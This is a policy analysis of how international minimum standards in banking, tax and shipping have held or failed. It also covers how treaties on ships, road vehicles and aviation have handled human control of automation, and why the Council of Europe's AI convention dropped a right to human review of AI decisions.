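If no state has a rule, each gets 2. Three states that adopt the capital rule together also get 2 each, so *k* is three. But each could get 2.4 by dropping out alone, so they have to enforce the deal on each other. A fourth state gets 2.5 by joining and 2.6 by staying out, so a mild threat is enough to make it join. A fifth gets 3.0 by joining and 2.8 by staying out, so it joins without any pressure, and so do the rest.

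For the interest tax, *k* is eight, because a state needs seven partners before it does better than 2. The advantage of staying out over joining also grows with the group, from 1 when no other state has the tax to 2.35 when all nine others do, because the last tax haven gets all the business.

Nobody has measured *k* for either case. Genschel and Plümper infer it from how governments behaved and from the economics of lending and deposit-taking. The inference is plausible, but it is untested because no small group of EC members ever tried a common interest tax among themselves. The Basel standard spread because banks began using the capital ratio to judge whether other banks were safe to lend to. The negotiators did not foresee this and expected outsiders to avoid a costly safety standard.

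### What later happened to bank secrecy

Twenty years later, the G20 group of large economies ran something close to an experiment on the tax side of this theory. In April 2009 it threatened tax havens with sanctions unless each signed at least 12 treaties promising to share bank information on request. The havens signed more than 300 by the end of the year, though almost a third were with other havens. Using confidential data on deposits in 13 havens, Johannesen and Zucman (2014) found in *The End of Bank Secrecy?* that a treaty between two countries, for example France and Switzerland, reduced French deposits in Switzerland by about 11 percent. But the money mostly moved to havens that had no treaty with France, and two years into the campaign the havens' total deposits were unchanged.

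In one case that became public, a wealth manager in France advised a client with $160 million in undeclared Swiss accounts to move the money to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay. The data do not show who owns deposits held through shell companies, so the true response may have been larger. Even so, the havens that cooperated least gained the most, as Genschel and Plümper would expect.

Their theory explains later events less well. Hakelberg (2016), in *Power in International Tax Policy*, reports that since 2014 more than 100 countries, including all the major offshore centres, have agreed to report foreigners' capital income automatically. This is roughly what the Dutch had wanted in 1989. The havens still disliked the idea. *How the United States Shapes Global Rules against Tax Evasion and Avoidance* recounts that Austria and Luxembourg vetoed an end to their exemption from the EU's version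 six times between 2009 and 2012. In *Coercion in international tax cooperation*, Hakelberg argues that havens lose from such agreements and that compensating them is politically hard to sell, so they seem to cooperate only when a great power forces them to.

A large enough threat can thus keep an agreement growing even when each new member makes staying out more tempting. The design of the 15 percent minimum has a similar effect, because a haven that stays out loses the top-up tax to another country. But this works only if the other country knows about the profit. A multinational's parent company has to account for the whole group, whereas the same top-up would have done little against German savers in 1989, because bank secrecy hid their Luxembourg accounts from the German tax office.

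### When markets spread a rule and when they do not

In *The International Politics of Harmonization*, Simmons (2001) considers what happens after the dominant financial centre adopts a rule. By this centre she chiefly means the United States, whose stock market then made up nearly half of the world's by value. She asks whether other countries gain by copying the rule and whether the United States suffers if they do not, and applies these questions to four kinds of financial rule.

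| Rule | Do others gain by copying it? | Does the US suffer if they do not? | How it spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank capital | Yes | Yes | Mainly through markets, with technical help from the BIS |
| Controls on money laundering | No | Yes | Political pressure, through a new international body |
| Accounts of listed companies | Yes | Very little | Companies adopted American rules to sell shares in New York |
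| Sharing evidence of securities fraud | No | A little | Agreements between pairs of countries |

Companies can want access to a foreign market enough to adopt its accounting rules without any treaty. To list its shares in New York, the German carmaker Daimler-Benz restated its 1993 results under American rules and accepted the embarrassment of seeing a profit of DM 615 million become a loss of DM 1.8 billion. Other large European companies later adopted American or similar international rules too.

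Money laundering is closer to the interest tax, because a country that keeps bank secrecy can charge more for it when others become strict. In 1988 Congress told the US Treasury to get foreign banks to record cash deposits above $10,000, and allowed the president to block uncooperative banks from the American payments system. The threat achieved little, partly because officials feared retaliation against American banks. The next year the OECD countries set up the Financial Action Task Force, whose members review each other's laws and press countries with weak ones to change them. Turkey made significant changes to its law after the group sanctioned it. But when Simmons wrote, money laundering was still not a crime in much of Asia.

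She acknowledges that the agreements on securities fraud fit her framework badly. The framework predicts little harmonisation in this area, yet American regulators had more than 90 such agreements on record by the end of 1997.

Simmons reports that by 1994 all 129 countries in a BIS survey had some kind of bank capital requirement, and 92 percent said they used risk weights similar to those in the Basel accord. But a country can adopt a rule without applying it strictly, which such a survey would not show. Tamura (2005), in *Preference Formation, Negotiations and Implementation*, found that Japan fell short of the spirit of the accord throughout the 1990s, even though its banks were under pressure from international markets. Regulators and bankers had long dealt with weak banks informally, and politicians did not want strict capital rules to cut off credit to small firms and builders.

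Simmons also doubted that a centre as large as the United States would give up its preferred rules to compete with smaller ones, and thought this would guard against a general decline in standards. But, as the American proposals of 2026 show, the United States can also loosen its rules because its own regulators have changed their minds. Europe has already started to adjust its trading rules in response.

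### Did Basel solve a shared problem or shift a cost?

In Genschel and Plümper's account, the Basel accord made its members better off. Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, deny that it produced joint gains. They argue that the United States wanted to shift income from Japanese banks to American ones, and got agreement only by using its market power to make the old arrangement unavailable.

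Oatley's *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation* traces the international standard for bank capital to a bargain in Washington. The nine largest American banks had lent the equivalent of 140 percent of their capital to Mexico, Argentina and Brazil, which could not repay them. Congress agreed to provide $8.4 billion for the IMF to lend to these countries so that they could pay the banks. In return, it wanted the banks to hold more capital. The banks objected that this would help their Japanese competitors, so Congress tied the higher requirement to an international agreement.

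Suppose Japan's payoff is 3 with no accord, 2 with the accord and 1 if the United States and Britain shut its banks out. Once its only options are the accord or exclusion, Japan signs, even though it was better off with no accord. In the prisoners' dilemma, by contrast, every state prefers a common rule to no rule.

Share prices offer some evidence of which game Japan was in. Wagster (1996), in *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks*, found that Japanese shareholders gained but found no significant effect on shares in other countries' banks. If investors had expected income to move to American banks, those banks' shares should have risen. According to Quillin, Japan had considerable influence on the final draft, and investors saw the accord as a victory for Japanese banks. Tamura writes that Japan's finance ministry found the foreign pressure useful because it could cite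 an international rule when domestic interests resisted its policies.

These findings count against the claim that the accord moved income to American banks, though American politicians may have wanted it to. Scott and Iwahara (1995), in *In Search of a Level Playing Field*, conclude that the accord did little to even out competition, since Japan and the United States still had different accounting, tax rules and policies for rescuing banks. Japanese banks did retreat later, but only after Tokyo share prices collapsed. *The International Transmission of Financial Shocks* shows that the capital requirement then led them to cut their lending to businesses in the United States.

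The redistributive reading fits the campaign against bank secrecy better than it fits Basel. *The redistributive impact of hypocrisy in international taxation* (Hakelberg and Schaub, 2018) argues that the United States imposed automatic reporting on tax havens without taking part itself. Most other governments may have gained from this too, so an agreement can solve a shared problem for some members and take income from others. That balance affects how long the agreement lasts, because when the pressure weakens, states that gain from the rule have a reason to keep it, while those that signed under threat have a reason to leave.

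### Five conditions

These accounts and the history of the three minimums suggest that a minimum standard is more likely to hold if:

- other states can check compliance, because the rule concerns a quantity or an object;
- members can penalise undercutting without the consent of the state responsible;
- states with large enough markets take part from the start;
- a state that joins late gains by joining;
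- states have little room to compete on what the rule leaves out.

The last condition comes from economic models as well as history. Buck and Schliephake (2012), in *The Regulator's Trade-off*, describe governments that can protect banks with capital requirements, which banks pay for, or with supervision, which taxpayers pay for. When savers cannot tell how well each country regulates, competition makes banking less safe, and a common capital minimum helps. But Schliephake (2013), in *Four Essays on Capital Regulation of Banks*, notes that governments may on average put less effort into supervision once capital rules are the same everywhere.

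The table applies the conditions to the three minimums, with the failed interest tax for comparison.

| Condition | Bank capital | Ship safety | 15% minimum tax | Interest tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others can check compliance | Mostly, though risk weights can mislead | Yes for equipment, poorly for what crews do | Yes, from company accounts | Partly: rates were public, but savers' foreign accounts were secret |
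| Members can penalise undercutting | Hinted at in 1987, never part of the accord | Yes, by detaining ships | Yes, but mostly not for American groups | No |
| Large enough markets take part | Yes | Yes | Yes at first, now without the US | No |
| Late joiners gain | Yes, through cheaper borrowing | Yes, through fewer inspections | Yes, through tax revenue | No, staying out paid better |
| Little room to compete on the rest | No | No | No | Never tested |

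None of the three successful minimums meets the last condition. Governments still compete over how they rescue banks, how thoroughly they inspect ships and how generous their tax credits are, yet the minimums have survived. Letting governments compete in other ways seems to reduce the protection a minimum gives, but not its chances of lasting. A government could even find a minimum easier to keep because it can loosen something else.

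Basel is an exception to the condition on penalties. The accord has none, yet most members have followed most of it for more than thirty years, partly because lenders preferred well-capitalised banks. Havens, by contrast, had little to gain from adopting money-laundering controls and automatic reporting, and did so under pressure. A penalty and a benefit to late joiners therefore seem at least partly interchangeable. Neither has been strong enough to keep the main financial centres on schedule with Basel's new trading rules.

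The minimum tax has also survived even though companies from the United States, the world's largest economy, are exempt. The United States had helped to create the tax, and once it had its exemption it let the rest continue. It fought the shipping carbon price outright, although other states could have checked and enforced that rule in much the same way as the IMO's safety rules. A minimum can apparently survive without one very large market if the government there tolerates it, but survival is much harder if that government actively opposes it. This comparison is suggestive at best, because American pressure may not have been the only reason the vote on the carbon price failed.

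### Few cases, and mostly successes

Bank capital, ship safety and the minimum tax are well known because governments agreed on them. Large markets took part in all three, but these cases alone cannot show whether large markets also took part in attempts that collapsed. The interest tax and the carbon price help, but they are two failures out of an unknown number. The table covers only four cases, while five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways. The conditions also come from the cases in the table, so they would be expected to mostly fit. A stronger test would collect both abandoned and successful attempts, and have someone score the conditions without knowing how each attempt ended.

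The effect of the minimums is also uncertain. Banks might have raised their capital after 2008 without Basel III, and insurers and cargo owners might have demanded safer ships without port inspections. Only the minimum tax has a good comparison group, the companies just below the revenue threshold, and that comparison so far covers a single year.

Some of the cases are also not independent of each other. The United States had a large part in the Basel accord, the minimum tax and the fight over the carbon price, so these cases may partly be repeated observations of how one country uses its power rather than separate tests of the same condition. US policy can also change with an election.

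Judgements of these agreements also change with time. Genschel and Plümper viewed Basel favourably before the financial crisis undermined that view. In 1997 they also described tax competition as unchecked, but within two decades the havens had agreed to report foreign savers' income. The minimum tax has been in force for less than three years, so judgements of it may change too.

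## Have states ever agreed minimum standards for human control of machines?

The minimums for bank capital, ship safety and tax deal mostly with money and equipment. Transport law is a closer precedent for human oversight of AI, because international rules have long required an officer on a ship's bridge, a driver in every vehicle and two pilots in an airliner. Governments wrote these rules when no machine could do the job alone. As automation improved, the companies paying these workers had more reason to want the rules changed. Governments have responded differently at sea, on the road and in the air.

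### A ship's master in an office

The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea requires every flag state to put its ships in the charge of a qualified master and officers. STCW, the IMO convention on training and watchkeeping, requires the officer of the watch to stay on the bridge or in a directly associated location, such as the chartroom. The 1972 collision regulations also require ships to keep a lookout by sight and hearing at all times.

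None of these treaties fixes the size of the crew. SOLAS leaves that to the flag state, which gives each ship a document listing the minimum crew it needs to sail safely. The IMO publishes principles for deciding the number, but a registry that wants to attract owners can interpret them loosely. A port inspector can easily check whether the crew matches the document, but not whether the document requires enough people.

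In May 2026 the IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) for cargo ships that can operate with few or no people on board. The code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is voluntary. In the preamble, governments acknowledge that the older conventions assumed a minimum crew on board.

Under the code, each ship should have a human master who is responsible for it at all times and has the means to intervene. The master can work from a control centre on land unless anyone is on board, in which case the master should be on board too. Several masters can take turns during a voyage, but only one is responsible at any moment. Remote operators can also keep the watch from land.

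Suppose a cargo ship with nobody on board is crossing the North Sea. Its navigation system planned the route, but the master, in an office in Bergen, had to approve the plan before the system could use it. The system can then change course to avoid a fishing boat without asking her. She should have enough time and information to understand the situation and, if she disagrees, be able to take over immediately with simple controls that are independent of the navigation system. If the weather becomes worse than the ship can handle, the ship should switch to a fallback state that its designers planned.

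The code therefore keeps human control but no longer requires the person to be on the ship. STCW still requires the watch officer to be on the bridge or in a directly associated location, so the code lets a flag state treat the office in Bergen as such a location. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*, one delegation objected that nobody yet had enough experience of these centres to decide the matter. The working group kept the wording.

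The code's chapter on crewing does not limit how many ships one operator can watch. A centre that runs several ships needs a crewing document for each, and every ship's flag state must approve the centre's plan for dividing the watches. Registries could therefore compete by approving small crews on shore, as they can now for crews at sea. The one safeguard is that a ship's certificate lapses when it changes flag. The new flag state should issue another only when fully satisfied that the ship complies, but it makes that judgement itself.

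According to IMO's *Autonomous shipping*, the organisation weighs the benefits of new technology against safety, the environment, trade, the cost to industry and the effect on personnel. The MASS Code also aims to avoid unintended barriers to new technology, which some delegations stressed in May, while others wanted human oversight to remain central. The Cook Islands asked what would happen to the many seafarers, particularly from developing countries, who would need other work. Germany and three other European governments had joined shipmasters' and transport workers' organisations to propose a new text for the code's chapter on people, in *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code* (2025).

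The committee's report records no government arguing that it needed looser rules to keep up with a rival. But such reports summarise positions rather than motives. Japan, for example, is testing four ships and two control centres to prepare for commercial use, so it has an industrial interest in rules that other countries accept.

IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026) gives the timetable for a mandatory version of the code. Governments are to develop it in 2028 and adopt it by 1 July 2030, for entry into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations thought this unrealistic and suggested 2036. The committee kept the 2030 target but accepted that it might have to revisit it. Governments are supposed to gather experience with the voluntary code in the meantime, but in May they ran out of time to plan how and postponed this to a meeting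 in December 2026.

Until the code becomes mandatory, port inspectors have no international basis for detaining a ship merely for ignoring it, although SOLAS and the other conventions still apply. One delegation reserved its country's right to regulate whether autonomous ships may enter its waters, which would be its own condition for market access.

### A car that counts as having a driver

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic sets common rules so that people can drive in each other's countries. More than 80 countries have joined, including most of Europe. Under Article 8, "every moving vehicle or combination of vehicles shall have a driver", and the driver must be able to control it at all times. The United States and China are not members, though the United States belongs to a 1949 convention that also requires a driver.

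By the 2010s some cars could steer and brake by themselves, and it was unclear whether a driver who let them do so was still in control. Governments settled the question with an amendment to the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which entered into force on 23 March 2016. The amendment kept the requirement for a driver, but a driving system now satisfies the duty of control if it meets the UN's technical rules for vehicles, or if the driver can override it or switch it off.

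A second amendment, in force since 14 July 2022, removed that need. Under the new Article 34 bis, a vehicle meets the requirement for a driver while it uses an automated driving system that complies with national law and any applicable international rules. A car with nobody inside can therefore comply with the treaty, which still requires every vehicle to have a driver. The article applies only in the country whose law allows the system, so it does not give a driverless taxi that is legal in Germany the right to continue into France.

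Both amendments took effect by default. An amendment to the convention passes unless at least a third of the members object or ask for a conference within twelve months, so a government that did not respond in effect supported the change.

The 2022 amendment removed a common minimum before governments had agreed on a new one. Each country could decide which systems were good enough to replace a driver. A UN regulation on automated lane keeping had existed since 2021, but it covered only cars with a person ready to take over.

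On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in Geneva, adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). It adopted two texts because countries belong to two different agreements. The first is a UN regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as number 185. EU countries, Japan and others that apply such regulations accept each other's vehicle approvals. The second is a global technical regulation under a separate agreement, whose members include the United States and China. A country that votes for a global technical regulation must consider it for its own law but need not adopt it.

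GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the global technical regulation, which requires manufacturers to run a safety management system and test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads. They must then present evidence that it can safely do all the driving, and keep monitoring and reporting on it after it goes into use. This institutional oversight of the manufacturer replaces much of the protection that a human driver used to provide on each journey. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, welcomed the rules but warned against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

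The international bodies justified these changes mostly by safety and the convenience of a common rule. In a 2018 resolution on automated vehicles, the UN's road safety forum gave its aims as safer roads, mobility and economic progress. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) explains that the latest rules should build public trust and spare manufacturers from dealing with differing national approaches. These are reasons for solving a coordination problem, like that of the two states in the earlier example that wanted a single form for reporting AI failures.

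National governments spoke more openly about competition. When Britain passed its Automated Vehicles Act in 2024, the government predicted an industry worth up to £42 billion by 2035, with 38,000 jobs. Germany legalised driverless vehicles in approved areas in July 2021, a year before the treaty amendment took effect, and the government said it wanted the country to take a leading role. Even so, German law requires a person to supervise the vehicle from a distance and be able to switch it off, which is more human control than the amended treaty requires.

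### Two pilots and a sleeping colleague

The Chicago Convention of 1944, the founding treaty of civil aviation, forbids pilotless aircraft to fly over another country without that country's special permission. The convention also created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that sets minimum standards for airlines. ICAO's standards allow a single pilot to fly passengers commercially at night or on instruments only in a small propeller aircraft with no more than nine passenger seats. National regulators also approve a minimum crew for each type of aircraft. A country that departs from an ICAO standard has to notify ICAO.

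The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) drafts the EU's aviation rules. According to EASA's *Introduction of extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO)*, the EU requires two pilots at the controls of every commercial jet and of any other airliner with more than nine passenger seats. One of them can take a short rest during the flight. On long flights, airlines carry extra pilots so the crew can take turns to sleep properly.

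Manufacturers proposed letting one pilot fly alone for long stretches of the cruise while the other slept, which could make the extra pilots unnecessary. AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase* reported in February 2023 that Airbus and Dassault were pressing for the change and EASA was considering it from as early as 2027. EASA had ruled out introducing flights with only one pilot on board by 2030.

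European governments took the idea to ICAO in 2022, before changing their own rule. Czechia presented the European Union's *An Approach to New Operational Concepts Involving Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, which mentioned both economic and safety benefits from more automation. According to the magazine Flying, the Europeans asked for a "safe and globally harmonized introduction" at an equal or higher level of safety. Costa Rica and the international pilots' federation objected in another paper published by ICAO. In December 2023 EASA set out plans for a European rule that would allow single-pilot cruising if it was at least as safe as having two pilots at the controls.

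EASA also commissioned a study of the risks. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) combined a survey, interviews with manufacturers and experiments in two flight simulators. Under the proposal studied, the second pilot would be away from the cockpit for about two and a half hours at a time.

They found that the second pilot does several jobs that no available system could do as well. One is noticing that a colleague has fallen ill. In an earlier simulation, a fellow pilot took 90 seconds on average to notice, and sensors were less reliable, especially when the ill pilot was only partly incapacitated. Another is catching mistakes. In one of the simulator sessions, the lone pilot chose an unsuitable airport for a diversion and corrected the choice only when the colleague came back.

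Waking the second pilot does not help immediately, because people can remain groggy for up to 35 minutes. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a pilot may have only 15 seconds to put on an oxygen mask. The lone pilot also could not leave the seat, even though healthy pilots go to the toilet about every two hours.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that cruising with one pilot "can currently not be demonstrated" to be as safe as cruising with two. This is weaker than a finding that single-pilot cruising is dangerous. Manufacturers had not given them details of some planned systems, so they could not judge how well those would work, and one experiment had few participants. EASA accepted the conclusion for current cockpits and kept the two-pilot rule. It wants new cockpit technology to be proven on ordinary two-pilot flights before it considers single-pilot cruising again.

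The study did not stop an imminent change. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that EASA had already said in January 2025 that the cockpit would have to change first. EASA does not expect a decision on new rules until the end of the decade, according to FlightGlobal's *EASA expects longer timeline to decision on reduced-crew operations in cockpit*. In November 2025 the North American pilots' union, ALPA, warned in its *RCO Update* (2025) that the pressure to reduce crews had not ended.

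Money was part of that pressure. Simons, Maher and colleagues (2025) report in *Aeromedical concerns about extended minimum crew operations* that supporters cited cost-effectiveness and more sleep for pilots, which would make longer flights possible. The federations of pilots, transport workers and air traffic controllers (IFALPA, ITF and IFATCA) argued in *Extended Minimum Crew Operations* that the idea rested on economic motives and solved no safety problem. The federations have jobs to protect, but Rutten and colleagues also doubted that the change would save money. Airlines would need new equipment and training, and Rutten and colleagues expected no savings unless regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours.

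In July 2025, 45 US senators urged the transportation secretary to oppose smaller crews at ICAO, according to Flying. They warned that if the United States did nothing there, global standards could deteriorate and put pressure on others, the union ALPA (2025) reported. They also worried about Americans flying on foreign airlines, whose crews the United States does not choose.

### Why only the pilots kept their seats

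| | Sea | Road | Air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | Watch officer on or next to the bridge | A driver in every vehicle | Two pilots in an airliner |
| What changed | Master and watch can be on land | An automated system can replace the driver | Nothing so far |
| How | Voluntary code, 2026 | Treaty amendments, 2016 and 2022 | Europe proposed a change, then postponed it |
| Human role that remains | Supervise and override | Left to national law | Unchanged |

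European aviation regulators tested a proposed change to cockpits before writing a rule. The people asking for the change had to produce evidence that it was safe, and they did not have enough. The International Maritime Organization wants autonomous ships to be as safe as ordinary ones, but it adopted its code first and will gather most of the experience afterwards. For road vehicles, governments allowed an automated system to replace the driver four years before they agreed how manufacturers should prove it safe.

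Other explanations are possible. An airliner carries hundreds of people, whereas the code for autonomous ships covers only cargo ships. Pilots have strong unions and passengers who sympathise with them. The savings from single-pilot cruising were also doubtful, so manufacturers may not have pushed for it as hard as for a more profitable change. Three cases are too few to separate these causes. The two-pilot rule may also change once cockpits improve.

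Support from large markets differed too. The United States says it has led the talks on autonomous ships since 2018 (U.S. Coast Guard, *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface*, 2026). China, the EU, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan jointly led the work on the driverless vehicle rules, according to Internet Info Agency's *UN Adopts First Global Technical Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Europe had no such partnership on single-pilot cruising.

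### Loosening a rule together

States may agree on a weaker rule because they prefer it, rather than because they are in a race to the bottom. In the earlier game between two states, each got 3 if both kept their rules and 2 if both loosened them. If automation improved until each would get 3.5 when both loosened, they should agree to loosen, although to an outsider the result would look the same as a race to the bottom.

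Negotiation is evidence against a race to loosen rules only if the governments could still have kept the strict rule. At sea they could, because few crewless ships were in service when they adopted the code. On the road it was much harder by 2026. Germany had changed its law before the treaty amendment took effect, and driverless taxis were already carrying passengers in American and Chinese cities. A government that disliked driverless cars could no longer keep them off the roads worldwide, so it could only choose between common rules for them and none, much as Japan in 1987 had to choose between the Basel accord and exclusion from foreign markets.

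Even so, negotiating a change lets governments attach conditions and hear from countries that would not have moved first, which a race does not. They let the master leave the ship, for example, but insisted on someone with the power to override it. When Europe asked ICAO for a common approach, opponents of single-pilot cruising had a place to object before any airline had tried it.

But governments can also agree on terms that benefit them and their industries but harm other people. Seafarers lose work if ships sail without them, and pedestrians bear some of the risk of driverless cars. Both groups can be worse off even if no state has undercut another.

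### If the machine is safer

Supporters of automation can reply that these rules were only ever a means to safety, and that keeping them once machines are safer than people would cause avoidable deaths. The strongest evidence comes from driving. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025) found that Waymo's driverless taxis had 85 percent fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over that distance. Most of the researchers work for Waymo. Such crashes are rare, so the exact figure is uncertain, and it applies to one company in a few American cities. But if other systems did as well, a treaty that required human drivers would be hard to defend.

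Airliners used to carry a flight engineer as a third member of the cockpit crew. In 1981 a task force appointed by President Reagan concluded that two people could safely fly the new generation of jets, and the engineer's job gradually disappeared. Flying has become much safer since then. Many other improvements contributed, but there is little sign that removing the engineer was a mistake.

The reply is a good argument for writing a human-presence rule so that regulators can drop it once a machine has been shown to do at least as well as a person. EASA applied that test and kept the requirement for a second pilot. An agreement on AI oversight could include the same test, but it would be harder to apply to many of the decisions AI systems now help make. Police and insurers record car crashes whether or not there was a driver, but nobody automatically records when a benefits office wrongly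 refuses a housing claim, and the claimant may not know the refusal was wrong. To find out whether the system makes fewer mistakes than officials do, the office would have to keep paying people to re-examine a sample of its decisions.

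## What does the Council of Europe's AI convention require on human oversight?

The Council of Europe's AI convention requires states to supervise AI systems in other ways, but it does not require that a person check an AI system's decisions or be able to overrule them. The negotiators started with a right to human review and dropped it during the talks.

The treaty's full name is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law (the Convention). The Council of Europe is separate from the EU and best known for the European Convention on Human Rights, which all 46 of its members have joined. The EU and eleven non-member states, including the United States, Canada and Japan, also took part in negotiating the AI treaty. A state that ratifies the Convention becomes a party to it and must carry out its obligations once the treaty is in force.

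### A right to complain, but no second look

Two articles of the convention come closest to addressing human oversight, but neither mentions a human reviewer (Council of Europe, 2024). Article 8 calls for "adequate transparency and oversight requirements tailored to the specific contexts and risks". Article 15 entitles people to "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights" where an AI system significantly affects their enjoyment of human rights.

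According to the Explanatory Report, the negotiators' commentary published with the Convention (Council of Europe, 2024), oversight under Article 8 can mean audits, certification, supervisory authorities or impact assessments, and even ethical guidelines and education programmes. Most of this is institutional oversight. The report also encourages parties to ensure effective oversight mechanisms, "including human oversight", but a party that ignored this would not break the treaty.

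In the earlier example, an AI system proposes to refuse a man's application for housing benefit. The benefits office is a public authority, so the Convention applies to its system. If the system significantly affects his human rights, the state must give him enough information to contest the refusal and a way to complain to a competent authority. Any right of appeal he already has must remain effective. But the Convention does not require an official to read the draft refusal before it goes out. A person may look at his case for the first time when he appeals, and if he does not appeal, perhaps nobody will look at it.

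Each state decides for itself whether an effect on human rights is significant. A government might find it awkward to deny that AI used for housing benefit has a significant effect, because the commentary lists welfare benefits among the uses of AI that could lead to human rights violations.

The Convention has firmer rules on institutions. Under Article 16, parties must have measures to identify, assess and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights. These must include monitoring, documentation and, where appropriate, testing before first use. Under Article 26, each party must have at least one independent body to oversee compliance, with the powers, expertise and resources to do so. A government that dismissed most of its auditors could therefore be in breach. Governments can give the job to an existing body, or to a unit inside a government department if it is independent enough.

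The Convention thus lets a government drop the human check as long as it keeps some form of supervision.

### How the right to human review disappeared

*Is There a Human Oversight Requirement in the AI Framework Convention?* (Amoroso, 2025) traces human oversight through the drafts. In December 2020, a Council of Europe committee listed human control and oversight among the principles that existing law did not explicitly guarantee. A year later, the committee recommended that the treaty include, as a minimum for the public sector, a mandatory right to human review of decisions that AI systems make or inform.

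| Date | Stage | Human review of AI decisions | Option of dealing with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | First draft | A right | Yes, where appropriate |
| January 2023 | Revised first draft | A right | Yes, where appropriate |
| July 2023 | After the first reading | No right | Yes, where appropriate |
| December 2023 | After the second reading | A mention of its importance, in brackets | No |
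| May 2024 | Adopted text | No mention | No |

These words were in brackets because negotiators had not agreed on them, and they were removed at the third reading. The final text still requires parties to try to ensure, where appropriate, that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, but it gives people no right to ask for a person instead.

Parts of the Council of Europe objected. In March 2024, its Commissioner for Human Rights called for an explicit right to human review of automated decisions. In April, its Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, unanimously urged governments to put human review back into Article 15. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the governments, adopted the Convention without that change on 17 May.

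The public record does not show who wanted the change. According to the commentary, 68 representatives of civil society and industry were observers on the negotiating committee. But the Drafting Group met in private, which Amoroso says departed from the organisation's usual practice. Amoroso cites a news article by Luca Bertuzzi for the claim that the United States opposed any binding language on human involvement in AI decisions. Critics saw the weaker text as part of a wider trade-off to win signatures from the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel.

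All four countries signed, but none has ratified. If these accounts are right, the negotiators gave up the right to human review and have so far received no binding commitment in return. The accounts do not show that the United States feared losing AI firms to countries with looser rules. A government may oppose a binding rule because it thinks the rule is bad, or because it does not want a treaty to decide the matter.

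### How much does "should" count for?

Paragraph 103 of the Council of Europe's commentary, on Article 15, covers human oversight. When an AI system takes or substantially informs a decision that affects human rights, the safeguards "should, for instance, include human oversight". A person could review the decision before or after it takes effect. Where appropriate, the system should also have built-in limits that it cannot override, and the people overseeing it should have the necessary competence, training and authority.

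If binding, this would rule out oversight by an official who has a minute per case and can only click to approve. Whether it is binding depends on the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets out how to interpret treaties. Courts start with the ordinary meaning of the words in their context. They can use supplementary material, such as records of the negotiations, to confirm that meaning or resolve an ambiguity.

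The Explanatory Report opens by stating that it is not an authoritative interpretation of the convention, which rules it out as part of the context for interpreting the treaty. A commentary by government experts can count as context, and that status would have given the report considerable weight. Negotiators at the Council of Europe took the opposite approach when they updated its data protection convention in 2018. The explanatory report to the amending protocol expressly states that it forms part of the context.

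Amoroso therefore treats the AI commentary as supplementary material. The commentary can help to explain Article 15, which is vague, and human oversight is the only example of a safeguard that the commentary gives. But "should" makes oversight a preferred way to comply with the article, not a compulsory one, and "for instance" weakens the sentence further.

The drafts are supplementary material too, so a court that consulted the commentary to interpret Article 15 could also see from the drafts that the negotiators removed a right to human review. That removal is evidence against reading the right back into the article.

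### Does human rights law already require it?

Amoroso accepts that the Convention's text contains no duty of human oversight but argues that human rights law imposes one. The European Court of Human Rights has consistently held that states must adopt effective rules to reduce foreseeable risks to human rights, as well as avoid violating those rights themselves. The duty to adopt such rules is known as a positive obligation, and it has traditionally applied to dangers such as hazardous industry and environmental threats.

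Amoroso applies the same reasoning to AI. AI systems sometimes misread a situation, invent information or go badly wrong after a tiny change in the input. People make different mistakes because they understand what a decision means, so a person in the process can catch many of the system's errors. Amoroso thinks technical safeguards, such as AI systems that check themselves, cannot at present replace human judgement. If so, a state that leaves people out fails to control a risk it could foresee. The Convention would then require human oversight indirectly, through Article 16, under which parties must adequately address the harm AI systems do to human rights.

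The first part of this is persuasive. A benefits system that wrongly refuses people money for rent is a foreseeable danger, and it would be odd if states had to regulate a chemical plant but could ignore such a system. But Amoroso cites no judgment that applies the doctrine to AI, so the claim that it extends to AI is a prediction about what courts would accept.

The argument is weaker on what a state must do about the danger. According to the commentary, states may choose how they meet their human rights obligations, provided they achieve the result, so a government could answer that it protects applicants through audits, testing and appeals. Amoroso's reply depends on the claim that nothing can replace human judgement, and two kinds of evidence count against that claim.

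Green found that people mostly cannot oversee algorithms in the way policies require. The convention's negotiators warned in their commentary that people may trust machines without good reason and approve their outputs without question. Suppose an AI system wrongly refuses 40 of every 1,000 claims. Hurried officials reviewing its decisions would catch 5 of these errors, while corrections made after an audit would prevent 20. A government that can afford only one of the two would protect more people with the audit.

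Amoroso anticipates part of this objection and asks for more than the presence of a human reviewer. Reviewers would need to be able to intervene while the system is running, know how it tends to fail, get an intelligible explanation of its output, and be able to disagree with it without being punished by their employer. Under those conditions the officials might catch far more than 5 errors. But meeting them costs much more than just having someone look at the output, and a court would have to decide how much of that spending human rights law requires.

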